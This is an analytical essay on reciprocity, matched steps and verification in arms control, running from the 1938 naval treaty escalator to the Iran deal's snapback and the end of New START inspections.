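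In early 1938 Britain, France and the United States suspected that Japan was building battleships above the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, and Japan refused to reassure them. After three months of talks, the three governments signed a protocol on June 30 that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches. The same day, Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, told the House of Commons that the new limit was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest the governments could agree on. Britain promised not to exceed 40,000 tons "for the present" and hoped the other European navies would do the same, according to UK Parliament's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938).

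The higher limit spread anyway. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported a week later that the Soviet Union had signed one too, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Italy joined in December. Japanese ships in the Pacific had therefore led to looser limits for navies in the Baltic and the Mediterranean. Britain's 40,000-ton promise looks like an attempt to reverse some of that loosening.

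The escalator worked as its drafters intended in that the parties still had a common limit and still had to announce new ships at least four months before starting them. But it relied on the parties knowing what Japan, which was outside the treaty, was building. The *Yamato*, which Japan had started in 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons, far more than the new limit allowed. War broke out in Europe fourteen months after the protocol, and the treaty let any party at war suspend its obligations.

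### What the law allows when the treaty has no clause

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention provides a default. It applies to a material breach, meaning either a repudiation that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end all or part of it. The rules for larger treaties are more complicated:

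- The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree, either towards the violator alone or for everyone.
- A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party can suspend its own duties towards everyone if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last rule was written with disarmament treaties in mind. Like the Hague clause, it allows one party's violation to release all the others, but the breach must be serious and each party must decide to suspend. Article 60 also bars states from answering a breach by suspending humanitarian rules that protect individuals, so one army's abuse of prisoners does not permit another's.

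The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how suspension works between two states. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply (Arms Control Association, 2019). In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia called the accusations unfounded and suspended the treaty too, claiming that American drones had violated it since 1999 (American Society of International Law). The treaty ended in August 2019.

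No court or inspector had ruled on either accusation. Even if the American charge was correct, suspension freed Russia from the limit it was accused of breaking. A state harmed by a violation gains from suspending an arms treaty only if it wants the forbidden weapons or thinks the threat of losing the treaty will bring the other side back into compliance.

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that an injured state takes to make a violator stop. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. It may act only against the violator, in proportion to the injury, and must stop when the violator complies. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.

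In 1978, France blocked Pan Am flights to Paris because the airline switched passengers to a smaller plane in London. The United States thought this broke the two countries' aviation agreement and prepared to stop Air France's flights between Los Angeles and Paris. Arbitrators found that the planned response was not clearly disproportionate. The dispute was easy to contain because each country could close its airports to the other's airline without affecting anyone else's.

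The World Trade Organization limits retaliation to the continuing harm and puts a figure on it, with arbitrators settling disagreements about the amount. In the dispute over European banana import rules, the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of trade a year, and in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. The United States spared Denmark and the Netherlands, which had opposed the rules. In 2000 Ecuador won the right to retaliate against $201.6 million of trade but never used it. A small country that closes its market to Europe does more harm to its own importers than to European exporters, so an equal right to retaliate is worth much less to the weaker side.

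### Retaliation that hits bystanders

The American tariffs in the banana dispute targeted particular European goods, but few climate or arms agreements allow such precise retaliation. Suppose ten identical countries have agreed to limit emissions, and each extra tonne does $100 of damage, which the ten share equally. One country exceeds its limit by a million tonnes, and another retaliates by emitting an extra million. The retaliation costs the violator and the retaliator $10 million each, and the eight bystanders $80 million in total. To make the violator lose $50 million, the retaliator would have to emit five million extra tonnes, and the bystanders would lose $400 million.

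A state that retaliates by exceeding its own emissions limit also has a legal problem, because it owes that limit to the bystander states too, and a countermeasure against the violator doesn't excuse breaking a promise to them. This is one reason people who want to penalize climate laggards tend to propose tariffs, which a later section covers.

A state can suspend a rule against using a weapon toward one country and keep it toward the rest, which is mostly impossible with a rule against having the weapon. The Geneva reservations could be selective because a state could fire gas shells at one enemy and still keep its promise to other countries. But a state that builds a larger battleship to answer a rival also worries third countries, because the ship can sail anywhere, and some of them will build in turn.

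A regional pledge can partly solve this problem if the weapon's range is short enough. A missile that flies 2,000 kilometers threatens Europe from western Russia, but not Japan. A state could promise to keep such missiles out of one region as long as its rival does, and respond only there if the rival deploys them.

### Russia's pledge on intermediate-range missiles

Russia made an offer of this kind without a treaty. On August 5, 2019, three days after the INF Treaty ended, President Putin promised to keep land-based missiles of the banned types out of each region of the world until American ones "are deployed there". In the same statement (Putin, 2019, *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation Vladimir Putin*), he said Russia would begin a full-scale effort to develop its own if it got reliable information that the United States had finished developing such missiles and started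 producing them. He told Russia's defense and foreign ministries and its foreign intelligence service to watch for this, so Russia itself would judge whether either condition had been met.

NATO rejected the offer that September. A spokesperson told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that it was "not a credible offer" because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, the cruise missile behind the American accusation. Russia would first have to verifiably destroy the missile, the spokesperson said. Russia maintained that the missile's range was under 500 kilometers, which would have made it legal. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether Russia was already breaking the pledge when Putin made it.

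Putin tried to meet the objection in October 2020. In his *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation*, he offered to keep the 9M729 out of Russia's European territory if NATO kept the formerly banned weapons out of Europe. He also proposed mutual checks, in which NATO would look for the missile in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia would examine American missile-defense launchers in Europe. This was an improvement because it added verification and named the disputed missile. But *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), concluded that in practice the offer would not ensure that Europe was free of Russian missiles.

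A draft agreement that Russia proposed in December 2021 was more lopsided. It would have barred each country from placing the missiles abroad, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other's territory. This would have banned American missiles in Germany but allowed Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, which could reach Berlin but not the United States. Washington still said it was willing to discuss limits, according to Liang's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025). The United States left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

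Over the next three years, the United States came closer to meeting the pledge's trigger condition but did not clearly meet it. It took a launcher capable of firing Tomahawk cruise missiles to a Danish island for an exercise in September 2023. It sent its Typhon missile system to exercises in the Philippines in 2024 and Australia in July 2025, and agreed with Germany to station missiles there from 2026. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Using the missile in combat is hard to reconcile with Russia's promise not to deploy it, which Russia had not yet declared over.

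On August 4, 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium "no longer exist". TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment* quotes the ministry's reason, that events were "developing towards the de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. That is a much lower bar than Putin's condition for ending the moratorium, which was that missiles "are deployed" in a given region. The ministry also ended the pledge everywhere at once. By then TASS was summarizing the 2019 promise as one that lasted while Washington held back "in any part of the world", which removes the regional limit that made the original offer interesting.

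Putin had never defined "region" or said whether a launcher that arrives for an exercise counts as deployed. The Typhon in the Philippines stayed after the exercises ended, so Russia could fairly argue that it had been deployed in Asia. Russia's argument about Europe was weaker because the planned unit had not arrived.

In May 2026 the Pentagon decided not to send the missile unit to Germany, after a public quarrel between President Trump and Chancellor Merz over the war against Iran (Liang 2026, *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt*). Boris Pistorius, the German defense minister, complained that this reopened a gap in Germany's defenses (Höller 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Russia did not resume its restraint. By September, Ukraine's military intelligence chief was saying that a Russian brigade with Oreshniks was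 stationed in Belarus (Terajima 2026, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*).

A rule like Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty would have worked better here. Russia would have had to specify which missiles it planned to deploy, where, and in response to what, and then spend three months in talks before acting. A Russian promise to resume restraint if the American missiles left, or never came, would have given Washington something to gain from cancelling the German deployment. Instead, the United States gave up the deployment and got nothing in return.

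## Splitting restraint into matched steps

A reciprocity clause frees a state from its promise after a rival breaks the deal, but it can't bring back weapons the state has already destroyed. States can limit that loss by dividing restraint into small steps and taking each one only after the other side has matched the previous one.

### A hundred missiles, all at once or ten at a time

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 missiles and agree to destroy them all. If A destroys all its missiles at once and B cheats, A has none left against B's 100. If they destroy ten at a time and A goes first in each round, A can stop as soon as B fails to match it, so it is never more than ten missiles behind. They can share the risk by letting A start with a half step of five. B then destroys ten, A destroys ten, and they keep alternating until A destroys its last five.

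| Arrangement | Most A can fall behind | Most B can fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Both destroy 100 on the same day | 100 | 100 |
| Ten steps of ten, A first | 10 | 0 |
| The same, but A starts and ends with five | 5 | 5 |

Thomas Schelling illustrated this idea with two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith without risking much money.

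Matched steps work only if each side quickly sees what the other has done. Suppose A and B agree to destroy ten missiles each on the first of every month, starting in January, but B only pretends to. If A finds out in mid-April, it has already destroyed 40. To limit its loss to ten, A needs the gap between steps to be longer than the time it takes to detect cheating. With four months between steps, the tenth step comes three years after the first.

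A shortfall of ten missiles also matters more as the arsenals shrink. After the first step, A would have 90 missiles to B's 100, but after the last, it would have none to B's ten.

### Why the last step is the weakest

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If the states divide the deal into ten equal steps, each step has a tenth of those payoffs. A state that cheats on one step gets 0.5 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If the other side stops cooperating in response, the cheater gets 0.1 instead of 0.3 on every remaining step, a loss of 0.2 each time. Cheating on the first step therefore gains 0.2 and loses 1.8 over the nine remaining steps. On the ninth step the gain and the loss are equal, and on the tenth the cheater loses nothing because no steps remain.

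If each state expects the other to cheat on the tenth step, complying on the ninth does nothing to preserve later cooperation, so both have a reason to cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth step, and so on back to the first. Real governments seldom reason that far ahead, but they can tell when a deal is about to end.

The deal is much safer if cooperation keeps paying after the last step. Suppose that, starting the year after the missiles are gone, continued restraint is worth 0.05 a year more to each state than a renewed arms race. At d = 0.9, that has a present value of 0.45, more than twice what a state could gain by cheating on the last step. Smaller final steps also help because they reduce the gain from cheating.

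### Osgood's rules

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one state to start such a sequence without a treaty. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* set out what he later called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules for the state that goes first:

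1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack. They make it safe to take limited risks.
2. Keep conventional forces strong enough to answer conventional aggression in proportion. Start in the calmest regions and move to the tensest ones later.
3. Take bigger steps if the other side reciprocates. If it doesn't, keep them about the same size.
4. Vary the kind and place of the steps, so that no one part of the defense grows weak and the rival has several ways to respond.
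5. Make it clear that the aim is to reduce tensions, and don't mix in threats.
6. Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy. Don't begin with a large, sudden one, which could look like a lack of confidence.
7. Invite a response without specifying exactly what it should be. A precise demand implies a threat, and Osgood thought that reciprocating voluntarily did the most to soften an opponent.
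8. Carry out each announced step on schedule, whatever the other side has promised.
9. Keep going for a considerable time, even without a response.
10. Make the steps unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book, including that a rival should not be able to predict the kind, place or timing of a step before it is announced. Bidgood notes that Osgood's later criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

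Summaries of GRIT sometimes add that the initiator should match any exploitation. Osgood's ten rules don't include this, though the first three come close. A state that followed them could answer an attack in proportion and would stop enlarging its steps, but it would still carry out a step it had already announced.

Under Osgood's GRIT, a state takes small steps whether or not the other side reciprocates, and enlarges them only if it does. This makes GRIT riskier than the matched steps in the missile example. A state that destroys two missiles a month for ten months without an answer ends up 20 behind, so its exposure depends on how long it continues as well as on the size of each step. Bidgood also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise and the temptation to cheat grows.

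### The thaw of 1963

Osgood regarded the events of June to November 1963 as the one real test of the strategy. On June 10, President Kennedy announced in a conciliatory speech at American University that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he also announced talks in Moscow aimed at a comprehensive test ban.

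Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within about ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25 and signed it on August 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. In the following months, as Russia Matters recounts, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear weapons material. They also withdrew a modest number of troops from the front lines in Central Europe.

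The exchange stalled that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, author of *The Kennedy Experiment*, is quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly on the episode. He thought the administration was worried about excessive Western hopes, increasingly bitter objections from allies such as West Germany, and an approaching election. The Soviets had also begun to offer their own initiatives. Washington had to answer them or spoil the mood, and it risked losing control of the pace. Osgood's rules are not much help here because they mostly concern a rival that does too little.

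Kennedy probably wasn't deliberately testing Osgood's theory. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes him as familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found that the catalogue of Kennedy's papers lists a copy sent by someone in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which shows only that the book reached the White House. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

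The thaw also has other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier. The early concessions also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962 and bombers were becoming less important than missiles. Neither side closed off its future options, and the treaty let both keep testing underground. The speech probably affected the timing, since Khrushchev responded so quickly, but both governments seem to have already wanted much of what they agreed to.

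### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

In June 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Reagan to propose that both countries stop nuclear testing. In late July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop on its own from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He kept extending the moratorium until the United States tested again in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) counts more than 20 American tests in those 19 months.

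Gorbachev followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced the step in advance, carried it out on schedule and continued it for a long time without a response. But he asked the United States to take exactly the same step, and the Reagan administration had several reasons to refuse.

In 1958 Khrushchev had started a similar moratorium, then abruptly resumed testing three years later. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that officials were determined "never to be taken in again". The 1985 moratorium also had no arrangement for verification. Its timing seemed suspicious because the United States was still modernizing its nuclear weapons while the Soviet program had slowed, and some American officials thought the Soviets had crammed in extra tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Some officials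 suspected Gorbachev was trying to limit Reagan's missile-defense program, and a Soviet document from 1986 suggests this was at least part of the plan.

The announcement didn't help. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on July 28 and went public the next day, which Matlock described as typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected. The White House rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada so that it could present the invitation as a reply. Moscow dismissed it as a distraction.

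The moratorium still seems to have had some effect. American and Soviet testing experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and the two sides measured each other's tests in 1988. Two older treaties limiting the size of tests took effect in 1990. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. Relations were improving for many other reasons, so it's hard to say how much the moratorium contributed.

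### The exchange of 1991 and 1992

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviets responded, and invited them to take similar steps.

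Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, to take bombers off alert, and to stop nuclear testing for a year. Bush announced more cuts on January 28, 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did the same the next day. The testing halt also prompted the bill in Congress that became the 1992 amendment discussed earlier.

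This was the fastest and largest exchange of the three, and it was the least gradual. Osgood had warned against opening with a large, sudden step, but Bush opened with one and got a quick response. That is awkward for the theory, and the rival explanations are strong:

- **Fear of losing control:** Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush wanted Soviet nuclear weapons in safer storage while someone in Moscow still had authority over them.
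- **Money:** Bush faced a growing deficit. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles.
- **Unwanted weapons:** The US Navy already wanted nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships, and some NATO allies wanted the short-range weapons gone. Both countries had largely finished modernizing.
- **Better relations:** The two governments had cooperated against Iraq and signed START I in July.

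Bush also handled the announcement more carefully than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev first, and Bush then phoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether this handling, the strong relationship or the size of the offer mattered most, and there are too few cases for anyone to tell.

Many of the withdrawn weapons went into storage, so a government could reverse much of what it had done by taking them back out. According to a December 2000 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the two sides had no agreed standards for carrying out the promises and no negotiated monitoring. As a result, outsiders still argue about how fully Russia kept its promises.

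### Steps fixed by treaty

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in December 1994. It set limits that fell in three phases over seven years:

| Years after entry into force | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads, by the treaty's counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

Each side had started with a little over 10,000 counted warheads, so the last cut, from 7,950 to 6,000, was the biggest. This goes against the advice to shrink the final steps, but START I left both sides with thousands of warheads. If Russia had ignored the last phase, the United States would have had 6,000 warheads to Russia's 7,950, a disadvantage that would have left it far from disarmed. The treaty also ran until 2009, so the limits and inspections continued for eight years after the last deadline. Both sides met the final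 limits on time in December 2001.

START I's successor, New START, expired in February 2026. Russia offered to stay within its limits for at least another year. In March, Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that Russia still appeared to be doing so "to some extent".

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. Each state with the most dangerous kinds had to destroy 1% of them within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and the rest within ten. Setting the steps as percentages helped to even out unequal stockpiles. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both had met the 45% deadline, the difference would have shrunk from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600.

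Russia missed the first deadline and didn't reach 1% until 2003. Both countries missed the final deadline, even after other members extended it to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The schedule survived because the delays came from funding and engineering problems and local opposition to the destruction plants, and inspectors could see that work was continuing. A rule that let either country stop whenever the other fell behind might have ended the program in 2000.

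The percentages covered only the chemical weapons that states declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

### The Iran deal and snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) relied on one large exchange. Under an interim deal in 2013, Iran had received some of its frozen money in instalments, which a later section describes.

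Iran had to act first in 2015. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It also filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. On January 16, 2016, inspectors confirmed that it had taken these steps, and the UN, the EU and the United States lifted or suspended most of their nuclear sanctions the same day.

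Snapback protected the other powers if Iran later cheated. New UN sanctions normally need a Security Council vote, which Russia or China can veto. Under the deal, any of the powers could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that complained could veto that vote by itself, so a deadlock would bring the sanctions back.

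Iran had no such protection against the other side. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, and he restored American sanctions in two stages, in August and November. Iran could only threaten to restart its program. It waited a year, then abandoned its limits in five steps, about 60 days apart, that it described as reversible. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. It had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

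The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany still had the right, and used it on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before it expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes on September 19, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

Russia and China never accepted this. A US–Iran memorandum of June 14, 2026, ended more than three months of war and opened 60 days of talks, but the dispute over snapback made it unclear how Iran could get economic relief, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). In September the UN's nuclear watchdog referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, while the committee overseeing the sanctions was paralyzed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear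 watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended independent monitoring of the sanctions. The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Russia and China argued that the deal had already removed all UN measures against Tehran (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). By October 1 the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

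Snapback therefore prevented a veto on restoring sanctions, but states could still veto the later decision about who would monitor them. Even when a penalty returns automatically on paper, it works only if governments are willing to carry it out.

### Choosing the size, order and reversibility of steps

A state should keep each step small enough that it could tolerate losing it, along with any further steps it might take before discovering a breach. This favors small steps, but very small ones reveal little about a rival's intentions. Suppose a state thinks it 50% likely that its rival is sincere, and a sincere rival would certainly take the first step. If 90% of insincere rivals would take it too, seeing the step raises the estimate only to about 53%. If the step requires enough sacrifice that only 30% of insincere rivals would take it, the estimate rises to about 77%. Washington thought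 Gorbachev's moratorium required little sacrifice, and this was a large part of the problem.

Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, but such steps can still be small. Destroying ten missiles in front of witnesses is probably a better first step than putting 50 in storage. Even then, the other side may not reciprocate honestly. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States later destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted facility. The Soviets signed the 1972 ban and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program.

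The side with more to spare should usually go first, because it loses less if the other side doesn't follow. Bidgood and Revill suggest waiting until both sides are at a similar stage of modernization, and discussing the step privately before announcing it. They don't expect nuclear initiatives to do well soon, because nuclear-armed states are now modernizing their arsenals and some are expanding them.

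Matched steps can fail to protect a state if its rival's steps are easier to reverse. Suppose A and B each start with 100 missiles, and at each step A destroys ten while B puts ten in a warehouse. After six steps, each has 40 ready to fire, but B can bring back 60. A's exposure grows by ten missiles with every step, although the steps look equal.

In the Iran deal, Washington could restore its sanctions with a president's signature, while Iran could not easily recover the uranium it had shipped abroad or its reactor core. But Iran kept thousands of centrifuges in storage, which let it rebuild and gave it some leverage after 2018. The stored centrifuges also meant that the other powers could never be sure how long the restraint would last.

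The simplest fix is for both sides to take the same kind of step. For example, A and B could store their missiles for the same period and then destroy them together. When the steps are too different for that, as with sanctions and centrifuges, the side that can reverse more easily could give the other enough notice to undo its own steps. If A needed two years to rebuild 60 missiles, six months' notice from B would leave A exposed for a year and a half.

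## Verifying the other side's restraint

Matched steps and reciprocity clauses protect a state only if it knows what its rival has done. Without a custodian to report this, the state has to gather evidence about conduct that the rival may be hiding. Verification involves four tasks: choosing what to observe, detecting a breach, detecting it early enough to respond, and deciding officially that it happened.

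New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026. For nine years its inspectors gave each side a good view of the other's arsenal, but nobody had the authority to rule that either side had broken the treaty.

### Choosing what to count

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. Warheads do the damage, but the limits on launchers were much easier to check because silos, submarines and bombers can be counted in satellite images, while warheads are small and hidden inside missiles.

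A count that is easy to verify can be misleading. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although bombers normally carry none and can carry many. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. Hundreds of them are at the bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. The counting rule let both sides avoid arguing about what each plane might carry, but it left most of these weapons outside the treaty's limit.

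### How much inspectors can find

Suppose a state has 100 sites and is hiding violations at five of them, and inspectors visit 18 at random. The chance that all 18 visits miss is 95/100 × 94/99 × … × 78/83, or about 0.36, so the inspectors find at least one violation about 64% of the time. That chance would be 18% if only one site had violations and 88% if ten did. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the five, the inspectors would need to visit 37 sites.

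Intelligence can improve detection more than extra visits can. If satellite images narrow the search to 30 suspicious sites that include all five with violations, inspectors who visit 18 of the 30 will find at least one of the five more than 99% of the time. If the list includes only three of the five, the chance is still about 95%. Intelligence is also the only protection against undeclared sites, because inspectors choosing from the official list will never visit them.

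New START gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Suppose a state declares 500 missiles and secretly builds 50 more of the same type. An inspector who finds an extra missile can't tell it from a declared one by its shape. But its number will be missing or belong to a missile that should be somewhere else, so one sighting can reveal the breach. This works only if the records are current, so each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile or took one out of service.

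Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons. At the missile bases, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. If a tenth of the missiles carried more than their declared number, ten checks would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections since 2011, close to the maximum of 36 a year for the two countries together.

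### Keeping secrets from inspectors

A state that is keeping its promise may still refuse inspections. Inspectors can learn how its weapons work, and an adversary could use a list of its sites to choose targets. The three common replies to this objection each have a drawback.

Inspectors can limit the data they collect. Under New START, hosts could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, began work on equipment that would measure a warhead's radiation but show only whether the warhead passed. The project ended in 2002 without putting the equipment into regular use. Such a device has to satisfy hosts who fear that it records too much and inspectors who fear that the hosts have rigged it.

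Managed access lets inspectors in but limits what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state facing a short-notice inspection cover equipment, log off computers and allow entry to only a random selection of buildings. This makes cheating easier to hide. If three of 40 buildings contain evidence and inspectors may pick ten at random, they have only a 59% chance of finding any.

A third party can also do the inspecting, as the IAEA does in many countries, so that a rival's officers never enter the site. But the inspectors are still citizens of particular countries, whose governments may use them to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Such reports give governments some reason to doubt that an international team will keep their secrets.

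The Federation of American Scientists thinks American, Russian and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon. *The Aftermath* describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use national or commercial satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This could probably verify limits like New START's caps of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It would do much less to verify the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, since satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

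### Detecting a breach in time

If cheating continues at five sites and inspectors make 18 random visits each year, there is a 36% chance that they will have found none of it after one year and a 13% chance after two. Whether this detection is fast enough depends on what the cheater can gain in the meantime, as in the detection-lag formula.

For New START, how much warning verification can give depends on the weapon. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by adding warheads to existing bombers and missiles. It could arm bombers within hours or days. Fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take several years. Yearly inspections can catch the work on land-based missiles while it is under way, but only constant surveillance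 would have much chance of giving warning about bombers.

A small breach is harder to detect than a large one but may matter less. In its last declaration, for September 1, 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit in 2024, but said it may have exceeded it "by a small number" for part of the year. Without inspections, the department could not tell whether it had. The department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security, so it treated whether a breach had occurred and whether it mattered as separate questions.

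### How New START's checks ended

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. The United States says it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022, but Russia refused an American inspection that August. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission a day before it was due to start, and it never agreed to a new date. The treaty's protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the date requested.

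In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to *The Aftermath*, he said it would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future arms talks would have to include France and Britain. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and answered with countermeasures, which the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described as proportionate and reversible. By June 2023 each government was withholding nearly everything the treaty required it to share:

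| Source of information | What it showed | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Actual warheads on a chosen missile | March 2020 |
| Data every six months | Total warheads, and warheads at each base | After September 2022 |
| Notifications | Changes in the status and location of weapons | Russia in February 2023, the United States in June |
| Telemetry (data from test flights) | How missiles perform | By June 2023 |
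| Satellites and other intelligence | Silos, submarines, bombers and bases | Still available |

Russia and the United States both said they would still respect New START's limits. Washington published its own warhead and launcher totals in May 2023, and the two countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under an older agreement. The United States responded to Russia's breach of the treaty's monitoring rules with the same breach but left the limits alone, so neither side gained an excuse to build more weapons. With less monitoring, however, each side knew less about the other's forces.

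### Keeping the limits without inspectors

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired, on the condition that the United States act "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). He also required that Washington not "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials" (RFE/RL).

Putin's offer had clear numbers and an end date, but no inspections and no one to judge compliance. Its second condition was vague enough to cover almost any new American weapon, including missile defenses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Putin's Nuclear Offer* called keeping the limits without verification insufficient, and the extra year worthwhile only if it led to deeper talks. That seems right for a long agreement, but arsenals change slowly, so the risk in a single year was modest.

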